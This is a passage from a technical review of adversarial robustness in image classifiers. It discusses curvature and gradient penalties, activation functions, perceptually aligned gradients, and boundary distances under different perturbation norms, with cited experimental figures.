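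The search's objective also matters in practice. Qin and colleagues trained one network with two-step adversarial training and another with two-step LLR, using γ alone. The first had 76.63% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. The second had 90.46% clean accuracy and 44.50% robust accuracy, and its γ values were similar to those of a network trained against 20-step PGD. LLR directly penalises the curvature that can make a weak training attack fail.

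### Why a small linearity error also limits the gradient

A small γ doesn't rule out a steep slope in general, since a steep straight line has γ = 0. Yet penalising γ alone was enough to match adversarial training on both datasets. Qin and colleagues explain this with a second inequality, which is specific to cross-entropy:

| δᵀ∇ₓℓ(x) | ≤ √( (2 / p_y) · (γ + e) )

Here p_y is the network's probability for the correct class, and e is the error of a quadratic approximation that treats the scores as linear. Cross-entropy is a curved function of the scores, so if a small perturbation could change the scores a lot, the loss would have to curve and γ would be large.

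Suppose p_y = 0.9, γ = 0.1 and e is negligible. The gradient term is then at most √(0.222) ≈ 0.47, so no allowed perturbation can raise the loss by more than 0.47 + 0.1 = 0.57. The probability of the correct class therefore stays at or above 0.9 × e^(−0.57) ≈ 0.51, and the prediction remains correct. This guarantee disappears if e is large, which may be why adding the gradient term helped much more on ImageNet (5.7 points) than on CIFAR-10 (1.75 points).

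A curvature penalty on a cross-entropy loss also affects the loss's slope. If the penalty makes a network more robust, that doesn't show that lower curvature alone caused the improvement.

### Penalising only the gradient

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran the complementary experiment. They trained a Swin Transformer on clean ImageNet images while penalizing the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. This penalty suits an ℓ∞ attack because FGSM would raise a perfectly linear loss by ε‖∇ₓℓ‖₁. Earlier researchers had tried similar penalties, but without competitive results on large datasets.

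| Radius | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 77.8% | 77.2% | +0.6 |
| 1/255 | 72.0% | 72.5% | −0.4 |
| 2/255 | 66.2% | 67.4% | −1.2 |
| 4/255 | 51.6% | 56.1% | −4.5 |

The penalized network reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255 and took about 63% as much computing time per batch. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy to about 76.2%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalized network had 39.60% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.05% for the adversarially trained network. That adversarially trained network was a weak baseline, though, with only 69.81% clean accuracy.

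At the clean images, the penalized network had very slightly lower normalized curvature than the adversarially trained network. The two networks had the same average gradient norm, 0.31, and the penalized network's Hessian norm was only slightly higher (0.79 against 0.75). If slope and curvature at the image determined robustness, the two networks should have been equally robust.

The curvature term in the loss grows with the square of the distance, so the growing gap in the table fits the earlier finding that the penalized network's curvature rises much more along the path of an attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues caution that the gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 might have been larger if they had trained the adversarial network for those radii.

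They also measured how linear the loss is between random points in the region, using the error measure from ELLE, a penalty that Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024 for one-step adversarial training. As *SORA* (2026) describes it, ELLE picks two random points near the image and a third on the line between them, then compares the loss at the third point with a linear interpolation between the losses at the other two. The squared error averaged 3.6 × 10⁻³ for the standard network, 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ for the one trained with the gradient penalty and 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ for the adversarially trained one. The gradient penalty thus left about twice as much error as adversarial training did, though far less than standard training. Applying the penalty at randomly perturbed images hardly helped, raising robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%. This suggests that the remaining nonlinearity lies mostly in directions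 that an attack finds and random noise misses.

How well the gradient penalty worked depended on the activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that used ReLU and made a second version with GeLU, a smooth function of similar shape.

| Training on ImageNet | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
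| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial | GeLU | 59.34% | 32.64% |

Clean accuracy collapsed as well, so the network had failed to train. The result therefore doesn't prove that gradient penalties miss a ReLU network's bending because it happens at the kinks. The failure does fit the paper's explanation that the slope of a ReLU network jumps at each kink, and gradient descent can't reliably minimise a penalty on a slope that jumps. The same failure may explain some of the earlier disappointing results with gradient penalties.

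### Activation functions that bend less

If a flat loss produces robustness, a network built from straighter parts might be more robust. For a network with one hidden layer and score difference F(x) = Σₖ aₖ σ(wₖ·x), where σ is the activation function, the Hessian is

∇²F = Σₖ aₖ σ″(wₖ·x) wₖwₖᵀ

so an activation with a smaller second derivative σ″ gives a smaller Hessian if the weights stay the same. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, tested several activations in ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. All the networks were adversarially trained at 8/255, so the experiment shows whether less bending adds anything to adversarial training. The smooth activations appear in order of decreasing curvature, with ReLU, which has a kink, at the end.

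| Activation | Robust accuracy on training images, end of training | On test images, end of training | On test images, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% |
| GeLU | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% |
| Mish | 57.00% | 49.18% | 49.62% |
| SiLU | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% |
| ReLU | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% |

Activations with low curvature greatly reduced overfitting, but almost entirely by lowering accuracy on the training images. Robust accuracy was 45 points higher on training images than on test images with LiSHT, and only 7 points higher with SiLU. At the best checkpoint, the activation with the lowest curvature had the lowest robust accuracy on test images and ReLU had the highest, though the differences are small. On CIFAR-100, SiLU was clearly better than ReLU at the end of training (24.29% against 18.81%), but the best checkpoints were again almost equal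 (25.82% and 25.91%).

Singla and colleagues also varied how sharply a single activation function, x · sigmoid(βx), bends. Its second derivative peaks at β/2. Robust accuracy on test images rose from 45.24% at β = 0.5 to 50.63% at β = 10, so more bending helped within this range. Similarly, the later paper *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that robustness is best when the largest second derivative is between 4 and 10, across several architectures, datasets and adversarial training methods. At β = 10, the peak is 5, which is within that range. An activation that is too straight probably limits what the network can fit, and a network must classify an image correctly before it can be robust on it.

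### How much of the robustness does flatness explain?

Standard networks have almost no robust accuracy at these radii. CURE and the gradient penalty never train on the labels of perturbed images, yet they reached 84% to 94% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in most of the comparisons above that used Qin and colleagues' strongest attack or AutoAttack. The exceptions were the ResNet-18 trained with CURE, which reached 77% of the figure for a larger adversarially trained network, and the ReLU network that failed to train under the gradient penalty. This much robustness is hard to explain if a flat loss is only a side effect. The rest of the gap seems to come largely from curvature farther from the clean image, which CURE and the gradient penalty barely control. LLR, which searches the whole region, matched or exceeded the adversarial training of its time.

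However, "flat" here has to mean both a small gradient and low curvature. None of these experiments lowered curvature while holding the gradient fixed, and the bound shows why lowering only one would achieve little in a network where both start out high. With a loss gap of 1, a gradient norm of 10 and a curvature of 100, the guaranteed distance is 0.073. Removing the curvature raises it to 0.10, cutting the gradient a hundredfold raises it to 0.14, and doing both raises it to 10.

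Testing Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' stronger claim, that adversarial training works by lowering curvature, requires a different experiment, one that trains a network adversarially while keeping its curvature high. Singla and colleagues' comparison of activation functions with different curvature comes closest. In the networks with more curved activations, the largest Hessian eigenvalues were higher but the best robust accuracy was no lower. Those eigenvalues also depend on the network's confidence, so they may overstate how much the shape of the loss differed between networks.

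## Why do the input gradients of robust models resemble the objects in the image?

Adversarial training changes both the length and the pattern of the input gradient. When displayed as an image, the gradient of a standard model looks like noise, while that of a robust model shows edges and other features of the object. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues described this as an unexpected benefit of robust training in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Researchers now call these gradients "perceptually aligned", meaning that they resemble something people recognise. This is different from the gradient's alignment with the direction of greatest curvature.

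### Plotting the gradient and following it

Tsipras and colleagues looked at gradients in two ways. First, they plotted the loss gradient for images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. Their only processing was to cut off values more than three standard deviations from the mean and rescale the rest, which they did to make the colour pictures readable.

In another experiment, PGD followed the gradient within a radius much larger than the one used in training, so that the image could change visibly. The result looked like a noisy copy of the original when the model was standard, but often looked like a member of another class when the model was robust.

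Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same procedure to generate images. They started from a blurry random image with roughly the colours and layout of the desired class, then ran PGD to raise that class's score in a robust ResNet-50. The images were recognisable, although the ImageNet classifier used to generate them was only 45% accurate.

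These pictures scored well on one automatic measure of image quality and poorly on another. Their Inception Score, which is higher when a recognition network classifies images confidently, was 259.0 on ImageNet, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is better when lower, was 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other networks, including the one that computes the Inception Score.

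A robust model's input gradient shows which features the classifier uses, and these may not belong to the object. Santurkar and colleagues trained ℓ∞-robust classifiers to tell horses from zebras, and some of the networks relied on the background. Following the gradients of those networks failed to turn one animal into the other.

### How can resemblance be scored?

Most of this evidence comes from people judging images by eye. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) wrote in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that no quantitative measure of alignment existed, and they too judged it by eye. They added that countless different gradients could be equally meaningful, since an image can be made to look like a cat in many ways. Rescaling gradients for display also hides their size, and researchers can choose the settings that give the best pictures.

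One can score this resemblance numerically by comparing the gradient with the image itself, as in the alignment score below, or with the output of an image generator. Neither comparison directly measures what people recognise.

It also matters which gradient one scores. Suppose someone adds the same function h(x) to every class score. The softmax probabilities stay the same, because the factor exp(h(x)) cancels:

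exp(fᵢ + h) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + h) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adding the same function h to every score changes each score's gradient to ∇fᵢ + ∇h, so a suitable h can make that gradient look like almost anything. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. The 2026 paper argues that robust classifiers resist such manipulation because the training attack depends on their gradients. That can't be true for the gradient of a single score, because adding h doesn't change the loss at any input and so doesn't change PGD either. The gradients of the loss and of the difference between two scores are safer to interpret, because h doesn't affect them.

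Gradient maps that resemble the object can still be unstable. An attacker can perturb an image slightly to make its gradient map look more like that of another image. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, ran this attack on CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to 34.87%. It closed about 40% of the initial gap between the two maps in the standard network and 38% in the most robust one. By this measure, robust training barely made the maps more stable.

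### From a distant boundary to a visible change

If the score difference F between the predicted class and its nearest rival is linear around an image, the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is a single DeepFool step, which is a multiple of the gradient of F. When F is nearly linear, a picture of the gradient is therefore also approximately a picture of the smallest change that flips the class.

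That change is easier to see when the boundary is farther away. The median distances estimated earlier for Paiton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks were 0.11 for the standard model and 0.84 for the robust one. Spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values, on the scale from 0 to 255, the first distance is a change of about 0.5 units, which is too small to notice whatever its pattern, and the second is a change of about 3.9 units.

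Distance alone doesn't explain why the change looks like part of an animal or a vehicle, since random noise of length 0.84 would be just as large. Adversarial training rules out noise that flips the class within the training radius, because PGD would find it, but this doesn't directly limit what the path looks like beyond that radius.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offered a reason for the pattern. They scored the alignment between an image x and the gradient of the predicted class's score as

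α(x) = |x·∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

which is the length of the image's projection onto the gradient. For a two-class linear classifier with F(x) = w·x and no constant term, the boundary distance is |w·x| / ‖w‖, which is exactly the alignment. A weight vector can be far from the boundary for a given image only by overlapping with it.

With w = (3, 4) again, the image (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and points in the same direction as w, so its distance and alignment are both 1. The image (1, 0) also has length 1 but points in a different direction, so its distance and alignment are both 0.6.

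### Where the link with distance breaks

A constant term is enough to break the equality. With F(x) = w·x + 1, the image (0.8, −0.6) has w·x = 0, so its alignment is zero, but F = 1 and the boundary distance is 0.2. In general,

distance ≤ alignment + |b| / ‖w‖

where b is the constant. A ReLU network behaves in a similar way. If it has no bias terms, doubling the image doubles every score, and F(x) = x·∇F(x). The distance predicted by a linear approximation then equals the alignment, as long as one uses the gradient of F. Bias terms add a quantity β to F, and the bound gains a term |β| / ‖∇F‖. Using the gradient of the predicted class's score alone loosens the bound further.

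Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using penalties of different strengths on the squared length of the loss gradient rather than adversarial training. On ImageNet, networks with a larger median boundary distance also had a higher median alignment. On MNIST, median alignment rose with median boundary distance until the distance reached about 2.4, then levelled off. At about the same point, the part of F due to the linear term x·∇F dropped sharply, so the networks no longer behaved like the linear classifier in the argument.

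The results for individual images support Etmann and colleagues' theory less well. Distance and alignment were closely correlated across MNIST images but not visibly correlated across ImageNet images. On ImageNet, x·∇f was also negative about as often as positive. The absolute value in α hides the sign, so the rise in median alignment means that these products spread more widely around zero, not that the typical gradient came to match its image. The theory therefore explains, at best, a trend across networks, and does not explain why a particular gradient shows a dog's ears.

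*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of the same argument. It caps the constant b relative to the weights w, so that |b| / ‖w‖ ≤ λ. The distance (w·x + b) / ‖w‖ can then be at most ‖x‖ + λ, and it reaches this maximum only when w points in the direction of the image x. So the most robust linear approximation around an image has a gradient that points in the direction of that image.

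Measurements by Walker and colleagues suggest that how closely input gradients align with training images depends on how much data the network has seen. On a subset of MNIST, this alignment fell as they added more augmented copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, where they trained the networks robustly, larger networks showed more alignment for the same amount of data. A gradient that reproduces a training image, including its background, may reflect memorisation as much as knowledge of the class.

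### The same gradients without adversarial training

If resemblance comes from robustness, other ways of making a network robust should produce it too. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested randomized smoothing, which replaces a network f by its average output over noisy copies of the image:

f̂(x) = E[ f(x + η) ], where every entry of η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

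The averaged network changes slowly with x, and its prediction provably stays the same within a certain ℓ2 distance. Kaur and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet images, smoothed it with σ = 0.5 and followed its gradient towards randomly chosen classes. They estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies and allowed an ℓ2 change of 40, which equals changing every pixel value by about 26/255.

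The images took on features of the target class, much as they did with an adversarially trained network. They were more coherent with more noise (larger σ). At σ = 1 the procedure tended to produce a single instance of the class, while at σ = 0.25 it scattered features across the image. Even at σ = 0.5, a synthesised solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes.

This evidence is entirely visual, and Kaur and colleagues chose to maximise the averaged class score rather than minimise the loss because the pictures looked better. Averaging could also clean up the gradient by itself. The gradient of f̂ is the average of f's gradients at the noisy copies, so patterns that vary from copy to copy cancel out. Etmann and colleagues' networks involved neither averaging nor adversarial examples, and the more robust ones still had clearer gradients.

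### Robustness to changes that leave the set of natural images

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the resemblance by where natural images lie in pixel space. Most points in this space are noise. They assume that natural images occupy a thin curved surface, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. A small step along this surface leads to another plausible image, such as one with a slightly different ear, while a step at right angles to it leads to an unnatural one, such as one with added grain.

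At any natural image one can split the gradient into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it:

∇f = ∇f_on + ∇f_off

For small Gaussian noise u, the output changes by about u·∇f, and its mean squared change is proportional to ‖∇f‖². If the noise contains only steps off the surface, the mean squared change is proportional to ‖∇f_off‖². The ratio of the two is

‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

A network is robust off the manifold if this ratio is small. The ratio is also the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the surface. Suppose the surface runs horizontally and the gradient is (3, 4). The ratio is 16/25 = 0.64. If training shrinks the vertical part to 0.4, the ratio falls to 0.16/9.16, or about 0.02, so the gradient lies almost entirely along the surface.

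Srinivas and colleagues state this as a theorem, but it is close to a restatement. The substantive claim is that robust training shrinks the off-surface part first, even though its penalties treat all directions alike. They argue that a network needs some sensitivity along the surface, because that is where one class turns into another. Reducing that sensitivity raises the training loss, while reducing sensitivity off the surface costs nothing on natural images. This works neatly for a gradient penalty, which splits into

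λ‖∇f_on‖² + λ‖∇f_off‖²

They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training behaves this way.

If the background of an image carries no information about the class, the best possible classifier ignores it, so the classifier's gradient should show only the object. The object is then the signal, meaning the informative part of the image, and the background is the distractor. This distinction disappears if the background helps to predict the class, as it may when there are many varied classes.

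### Three regimes of robustness

To test this account, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, randomized smoothing or ℓ2 adversarial training, at many strengths and with ten random seeds. They estimated the surface's directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They added noise of a fixed size either along the surface or at right angles to it, and measured how much the output changed.

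They also needed a reference for what the gradient should look like. They used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Its denoiser D gives a direction,

(D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

in which the image becomes more probable. They compared this with the classifier's gradient using LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on the activations of a recognition network.

All three training methods went through the same stages as the strength increased.

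| Regime | Sensitivity off the surface | Sensitivity along the surface | Accuracy | Similarity to the diffusion model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Higher than along the surface, but falling | Roughly constant | High | Low, rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than along the surface | Roughly constant | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Still lower | Falling | Falling steeply | Falling |

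"Bayes-aligned" refers to the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible classifier given full knowledge of the data. On ImageNet, similarity to the diffusion model also rose with robustness. When Srinivas and colleagues trained excessively robust networks on ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, both accuracy and similarity eventually fell.

The decline at high strength is useful evidence because we wouldn't expect it if more robustness always gave better gradients. The boundary-distance argument doesn't obviously explain it either.

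The reference direction doesn't quite match the theory, though. By Bayes' rule, the ideal classifier's gradient is

∇log p(y|x) = ∇log p(x|y) − ∇log p(x)

Srinivas and colleagues use the first term on the right as a stand-in for the whole. That term includes changes that would make any picture more natural, including its background. The ideal classifier should ignore these changes. A high similarity is therefore stronger evidence that gradients lie along the data manifold than that they pick out the object.

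The test of the second claim used MNIST digits with a letter "A" added as a distractor. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network. This tests the claim directly, but only with a very simple background.

### How close do robust networks come to natural images?

Some work since 2023 has relied on the manifold account. For example, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses it to justify generating explanations with robust networks, but does not test the account.

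Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested a related prediction. For each class, they estimated the dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed 0.9.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the set of inputs confidently assigned to a class had about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions by one measure, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. Most inputs that the network confidently classifies as a cat therefore look like noise to a person. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, and images lay farther from those sets. Even in the most robust networks, the sets had far more dimensions than natural images do,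 and only samples from the lowest-dimensional sets somewhat resembled their class.

This fits the idea that robustness removes sensitivity to unnatural changes, and suggests that current networks have lost only part of that sensitivity. But two features of the method could exaggerate the correlation. First, Salvatore and colleagues note that robust networks typically give only 60–70% probability to correctly classified test images, against 95% or more for standard ones, so a threshold of 0.9 is much stricter for them. Second, if a network reaches 0.9 after a tiny step, the sample keeps nearly all the variation of its starting noise. The estimated dimension may therefore partly measure how far an image must move to change class, which is close to measuring robustness itself.

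### Does training for aligned gradients make a network robust?

Ganz and colleagues reversed the question. They trained networks on clean images only, with an extra term that rewards gradients for pointing in a chosen direction:

cross-entropy + λ Σ_y [ 1 − cos( ∇f_y(x), g(x, y) ) ]

The sum runs over all classes, and g(x, y) is a target direction: moving image x along it should make the image look more like class y. The cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so the term doesn't directly reward small gradients.

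They tried several targets. The simplest was r − x, which points from the image x towards a representative r of the class. The representative could be a fixed training image, the average image of the class or the image in the class nearest to x. For the most elaborate target, they used a diffusion model to compute the full difference in Bayes' rule above. They then measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack.

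| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| | One fixed image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| | Class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| | Nearest image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| | Diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
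| Vision transformer | Standard | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| | Diffusion model | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.10% |
| | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |
| | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% |

In the ResNet-18, training with the diffusion targets gave 91% of the ℓ2 robustness of ℓ2 adversarial training, without any perturbed training images. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, twice the adversarial training radius, it did better than adversarial training (30.43% against 18.81%). At an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, however, its accuracy was only 1.92%. The larger advantage in the patch-based vision transformer is weaker evidence about alignment, because the adversarially trained transformer did poorly even on clean images.

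Raising λ made the gradients look more meaningful and the networks more robust. Adding the extra term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and perturbed images, also raised ℓ∞ robust accuracy from 43.54% to 45.78% and ℓ2 robust accuracy from 57.41% to 62.66%.

These results show that one can reach substantial robustness by shaping gradients, but they don't isolate resemblance as the cause. A network whose gradients matched r_y − x exactly, in length as well as direction, would have the scores

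f_y(x) = −½‖x − r_y‖² + constant

and, with fixed representatives, the difference between any two scores would be a linear function of x. Its decision boundaries would be flat. So the simple targets also push the network towards the smoothness that earlier experiments linked to robustness. It fits this reading that one fixed image per class, a crude guide to what a class looks like, worked better in the ResNet-18 than the nearest image, which changes from input to input. Training towards a fixed noise image for each class would help to separate the two explanations, since those targets are just as smooth but resemble nothing.

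## How do the changes depend on perturbation norm, dataset and model size?

Most of the measurements so far come from CIFAR-10 networks trained in one norm at one radius. In other settings, adversarial training still usually moves the boundary away from the images, but by very different amounts. In one case, the boundary moved closer in a norm that training had not used.

### Why radii in different norms are not comparable

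On CIFAR-10, researchers often use an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 or an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and each allows perturbations that the other excludes. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well over the ℓ2 radius. Changing a single pixel value by 0.5, half the full range, stays within the ℓ2 radius but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

A perturbation that changes only k pixel values, each by 8/255, has ℓ2 length √k × 0.031, which reaches 0.5 at k = 254. The ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 therefore allows larger changes than the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 when they are spread evenly over more than 254 of the 3,072 values, and smaller changes when they are concentrated in fewer.

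For an image with n pixel values, the two norms always satisfy

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

A network that withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 8/255 is guaranteed to withstand ℓ2 perturbations only up to 8/255 ≈ 0.031. One that withstands every ℓ2 perturbation up to 0.5 is guaranteed to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations only up to 0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3/255. Whether either network withstands larger perturbations in the other norm has to be measured.

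### Does the boundary move in norms that training did not use?

Mickisch and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adversarial training in one norm can increase the distance to the decision boundary in another, because training with ℓ∞ attacks nearly doubled the ℓ2 distance on MNIST. However, they measured distance only with DeepFool.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced a stronger minimum-norm attack, FAB, and compared it with other attacks on standard, ℓ∞-trained and ℓ2-trained networks. The table gives the shortest average distance that any of the attacks found. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so minimizing it tends to produce attacks that alter few pixels.

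| Dataset | Training | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 0.066 | 1.00 | 6.04 |
| | ℓ∞ | 0.326 | 1.12 | 3.36 |
| | ℓ2 | 0.170 | 2.24 | 12.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 0.006 | 0.21 | 2.87 |
| | ℓ∞ | 0.024 | 0.73 | 5.79 |
| | ℓ2 | 0.019 | 0.70 | 7.94 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training in one norm also increased the boundary distance in the others. Training against ℓ∞ attacks made the ℓ2 distance 3.5 times longer, and training against ℓ2 attacks made the ℓ∞ distance about 3 times longer. The ℓ1 distance at least doubled in both cases.

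On MNIST, ℓ∞ training made the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary five times longer but the ℓ2 distance only 12% longer, and it cut the ℓ1 distance by 44%. The boundary moved away in directions that change many pixels a little and came closer in directions that change a few pixels a lot. On average, the network seems to withstand any change of less than about 0.326 per pixel. Across MNIST's 784 pixels, such changes can have an ℓ2 length of up to √784 × 0.326 ≈ 9, yet a more concentrated change with an ℓ2 length of 1.12 is enough to change its prediction.

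*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) gave an earlier sign of this weakness. Mądry's group had held a competition to attack its robust MNIST network that limited the change to each pixel to 0.3. Sharma and Chen dropped that limit and used an attack that favours a small ℓ1 norm. Their adversarial examples had a high average ℓ∞ norm but little visible distortion.

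The FAB results also cast doubt on the MNIST part of Mickisch and colleagues' conclusion. On the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, DeepFool put the average ℓ2 distance at 4.95, more than four times the 1.12 that FAB found. On the standard network, the two attacks nearly agreed, at 1.13 and 1.00. DeepFool alone would have shown a fourfold increase in distance, whereas FAB found an increase of about 12%. Mickisch and colleagues used a different architecture, so their result isn't necessarily wrong, but search error could account for all of a twofold gap. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool overestimated the ℓ2 distance by about 30% for all three networks, so its error nearly cancels in comparisons between them.

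### An ℓ∞-trained network with a closer boundary

Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023) also used DeepFool to compare the three kinds of training on CIFAR-10 in *Not So Robust After All*. They trained the ResNet-18 networks themselves, with five PGD steps, and used pretrained ResNet-50 networks whose robust versions were trained with 20 steps.

| Network | Training | Mean ℓ2 distance | Mean ℓ∞ distance |
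|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 0.179 | 0.023 |
| | ℓ2 | 0.659 | 0.082 |
| | ℓ∞ | 0.102 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 0.170 | 0.020 |
| | ℓ2 | 1.373 | 0.162 |
| | ℓ∞ | 1.180 | 0.303 |

The ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 had a mean ℓ∞ distance of 0.014, or about 3.5/255, which is smaller than both its training radius and the standard network's distance. But it kept 57% accuracy under an ℓ∞ PGD attack, compared with 7% for the standard network. Garaev and colleagues concluded that DeepFool may be an unreliable measure of robustness.

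A poor DeepFool search makes distances too long, not too short, so it can't explain this result. A more likely explanation is that this network was not very robust and the PGD test was too weak to show it. Its clean accuracy was 94%, only one point below the standard network's, while the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50's was 87%. The ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 also did better against the ℓ∞ attack, with 61% accuracy. The ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50, by contrast, had an ℓ2 distance seven times the standard one.

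The ℓ∞ column overstates the true ℓ∞ distances, probably because DeepFool minimised the ℓ2 length and the column lists the largest change to any pixel value in those perturbations. In five of the six rows, the ℓ2 distance is only 7 to 9 times the listed ℓ∞ distance, compared with 30 to 37 times in the FAB measurements on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50, for example, has a listed mean of 0.303, but five steps of PGD at a radius of 0.25 cut its accuracy to 5.2%, so nearly all images had a boundary within 0.25.

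In accuracy tests on the ResNet-50 networks, each network did better than the other against attacks in the norm it was trained on, but both kept a good deal of accuracy when the norm was switched. Under PGD at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the ℓ2-trained network had 75% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one 66%. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.025, the ℓ2-trained network had 54% and the ℓ∞-trained one 68%.

### Training against several norms at once

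Since protection in one norm doesn't guarantee protection in another, several groups have trained against more than one norm. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proposes training either on the examples from every attack or, for each image, only on the most damaging example. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) writes the training objective with an inner maximum over the union of the allowed regions. The simplest ways to approximate this maximum multiply the computation needed for adversarial training by the number of attacks.

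Attacks in different norms find very different perturbations. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) found that, on standard networks, no adversarial examples from an ℓ1 attack fell within the ℓ∞ limit, and none from an ℓ∞ attack fell within the ℓ1 limit, on any of the datasets. So a network can't become robust to both attacks merely by learning to handle examples from one.

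If the boundary is flat, however, training in two norms also protects against a third. For a linear score difference F(x) = w·x + b, the distance in each norm is F divided by the dual norm of w:

d∞ = F / ‖w‖₁,  d₂ = F / ‖w‖₂,  d₁ = F / ‖w‖∞

The sum of squared weights is at most the largest weight times the sum of the weights, in absolute value, so ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖∞ · ‖w‖₁. It follows that

d₂ ≥ √(d₁ · d∞)

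For w = (3, 4) and F = 1, the distances are d₁ = 0.25 and d∞ = 0.143, so d₂ must be at least 0.189, and its true value is 0.20. Pushing the boundary out in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ therefore also pushes it out in ℓ2. This argument fails for a curved boundary, which can bend towards the image between the directions that the two attacks explore. The flattening from adversarial training may therefore be one reason why protection in one norm carries over to others. The average distances in the FAB table satisfy the inequality for all six networks, although this alone does not show that their boundaries are flat.

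Papers on multi-norm training usually report accuracy rather than distance. *RAMP* (2024), for example, mainly reports union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack in the set. Geometrically, this is the share of images whose ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances to the decision boundary all exceed the corresponding radius. Union accuracy doesn't show how far beyond the radius the boundary lies, or whether increasing the distance in one norm reduces it in another.

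### The training radius

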